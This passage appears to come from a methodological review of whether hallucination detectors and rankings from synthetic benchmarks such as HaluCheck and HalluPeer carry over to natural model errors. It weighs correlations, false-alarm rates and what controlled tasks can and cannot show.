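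*HalluPeer* (2026) gives a more favourable result. The researchers trained detectors on peer reviews from one scientific conference, into which a language model had inserted errors. They then tested the detectors on 1,161 reviews from a different conference, in which annotators had found 20 errors made by the reviewers themselves. The best detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors. If each error was in a separate review, about 250 flags were false alarms and only about 7% were correct. Twenty errors are also too few to show that the detector misses nothing, since a detector that misses 10% of errors would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

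Several studies report that detectors carry over well to text from other models, but none of these comparisons tests the harder change from planted errors to unprompted ones. In *HalluPeer*, detectors lost only 0.01 to 0.02 in F1 on the main task when a different model inserted the errors. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) reports that detectors trained on generated errors also generalise to other generators, error patterns and tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's outputs usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of their original performance when applied to another model's outputs. Changing the model that produces the text therefore seems to matter little.

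*Grounding Probes* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from natural to synthetic text. The researchers trained probes on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses written from supplied documents, in which people had marked the unsupported parts. They then tested the probes on HaluEval, whose creators deliberately had a model write false responses.

| HaluEval task | AUROC, over four observer models |
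|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837 to 0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682 to 0.804 |
| Summarisation | 0.643 to 0.704 |

An observer model reads a finished text so that a probe can use its internal activity. For three of the four observers, the probes did better on HaluEval's questions than on the natural data they were trained on. Dialogue was new to the probes, which may explain their lower scores there, but they had been trained on summarisation and still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. The change from natural to synthetic errors can't fully explain these differences, because it was the same for all three tasks. HaluEval's false answers may be easier to spot than its false summaries.

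### Errors modelled on real ones

A designer can try to narrow the gap by copying the errors that models make. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that numbers and dates were among the details models most often get wrong in biographies and similar texts. They then had three models plant errors of the same kinds in Wikipedia passages, answers to factual questions and records of AI agents at work. In one altered passage, Samsung's television service runs on webOS, which is LG's system. In one agent record, a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports it as 8. The test, HaluCheck, contains about 43,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese.

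Qiu and colleagues checked whether their changes left obvious traces by comparing the perplexity of the altered and original texts (perplexity is higher for less predictable text). In Chinese, the two were almost equal (16.74 for altered texts and 16.67 for originals). In English, the altered texts scored 12.14 and the originals 11.05. The researchers take these figures as a sign that the changes look natural, but the English gap is about 10%, and because a change often affects only a few words, the difference at those words could be much larger. In a manual check of 100 examples from each subset, 84% of the changes to Chinese agent records were valid, compared with about 98% of the changes to text.

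Training on HaluCheck improved two smaller models' scores on HaluCheck itself. On other test sets, the models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on agent records. The agent records contained errors from real agent runs, so that drop is evidence against transfer to natural errors. But the English answers were deliberately written to be wrong, as HaluCheck's were, so detectors can fail to carry over even between two sets of deliberate errors. A drop in score on natural data therefore doesn't by itself show that naturalness is the cause.

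### Whether the same models come out ahead

HaluCheck also provides the best available evidence on rankings, though it ranks models by how well they detect errors. Qiu and colleagues had 14 models look for errors in HaluCheck and in test sets that the researchers classify as natural. The table gives the correlation between each model's results on HaluCheck and on those test sets.

| Measure | English text | Chinese text | English agent records |
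|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Recall (share of errors found) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| How often the model declined to decide | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

For text, models that do well on planted errors clearly tend to do well on natural ones too. However, part of the natural set came from FAVA, whose status is disputed, and the 14 models range from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, as it did for the automatic biography scores that Lage and Ostermann compared.

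The agent results are harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 65.8% and 72.4% on HaluCheck's English agent records, so there was little difference in accuracy for a test on natural text to reproduce. With so few models, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.64. The high correlation for recall may arise mainly because some models flag records more readily than others on both sets. In the natural set, 443 of the 693 records contained a hallucination, so a model that flagged every record would have been 64% accurate, compared with 50% on HaluCheck's balanced set.

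Qiu and colleagues also found that models that wrote more accurate descriptions in Chinese were better at locating planted errors in Chinese passages, with a correlation of 0.83. They suggest that both tasks draw on the same memory of facts. That is reasonable, but stronger models are better at most tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that memory is the cause.

A developer choosing a chatbot would want to know how closely models' hallucination rates in a synthetic task correlate with their rates in natural text, but nobody seems to have published that correlation. The tests by Bang and colleagues allow a very small comparison. Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated less often than GPT-4o both on invented things (7% against 42%) and on Wikipedia questions (27% against 45%). But two models would rank in the same order on both tests half the time by chance, and Llama's tendency to refuse could explain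 both results.

The three models compared in HalluWorld provide little evidence on whether results carry over. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 makes the fewest errors in the gridworld, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order is the same in the terminal, but in chess Sonnet ranks second and Opus third. A proper study would need many more models. If 14 models gave a correlation of 0.6, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.86, and even with 50 models the range would be 0.39 to 0.75. These ranges also assume the models are independent, but several versions from one company are not.

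Rankings of detection methods may not carry over from synthetic tasks to natural text. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 ways of measuring a model's uncertainty on RAGTruth and on three HalluLens tests, one of which uses invented names. The rankings varied substantially between settings, although several methods stayed near the bottom in all of them. The settings also differ in how answers were labelled. People labelled RAGTruth for unsupported text, while a judge labelled the answers about invented names by whether the model had abstained. A method's rank can change because of this difference in labelling, even if the method measures uncertainty equally well in both settings.

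### What control makes possible

The strongest argument for synthetic tasks is that researchers often can't separate the causes of hallucination in natural data. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for a configuration file. The agent may name the right file when it sees the full directory, invent a path when it sees only part of it, and give a different wrong path when an old log contradicts the directory.

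Suppose a researcher collects real records and finds that agents name the wrong file 5% of the time in short records and 30% in long ones. If nearly all the long records also contain an outdated log, the researcher can't tell whether length or the log caused the errors. A program can write the missing combinations, a long record without the log and a short one with it, and repeat each a thousand times. The researcher needs to know the cause to choose between shortening the record and removing old logs.

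In ordinary training text, a fact that appears often usually also appears in many wordings, so the effects of repetition and variety are hard to separate. Allen-Zhu and Li could separate them by using invented biographies. If their explanation for wrong answers about stored facts is right, rephrasing a question should sometimes help ordinary models too. Kim and colleagues found that it does, though lucky guesses may account for some of the improvement. Testing a prediction like this on natural text seems the most defensible way to carry a result over, because it doesn't assume that any percentage will stay the same.

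### What control leaves out

The strongest objection is that many natural errors come from ambiguity and conflict, which synthetic tasks remove by design. Every name Orca produced was either on the list or not, but a summary of a meeting can be harder to judge. If one person proposes a budget cut and nobody objects, saying that the group "agreed" to it may be a fair inference or a hallucination. Training on lists of names can't teach a model which inferences readers will accept.

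Designers can add conflicting information to a synthetic task, such as false notice boards in a gridworld, but the test then measures whether a model follows their rule for resolving the conflict. Nobody has supplied a rule for two official reports that disagree about alcohol, and the model's mistake may be to act as if one existed. A perfect score in the gridworld doesn't show whether a model would avoid that mistake.

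The objection is weaker for errors as clear-cut as a wrong name on a list, such as a false date or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The share of errors that are this clear-cut depends on the task. In Bao and colleagues' test, which used passages hard for detectors, about three-fifths of GPT-4o's faulty summaries had a fault that the annotators called unwanted. The other two-fifths had only benign or questionable faults, and a program could label these only after its designer had decided whether they were errors.
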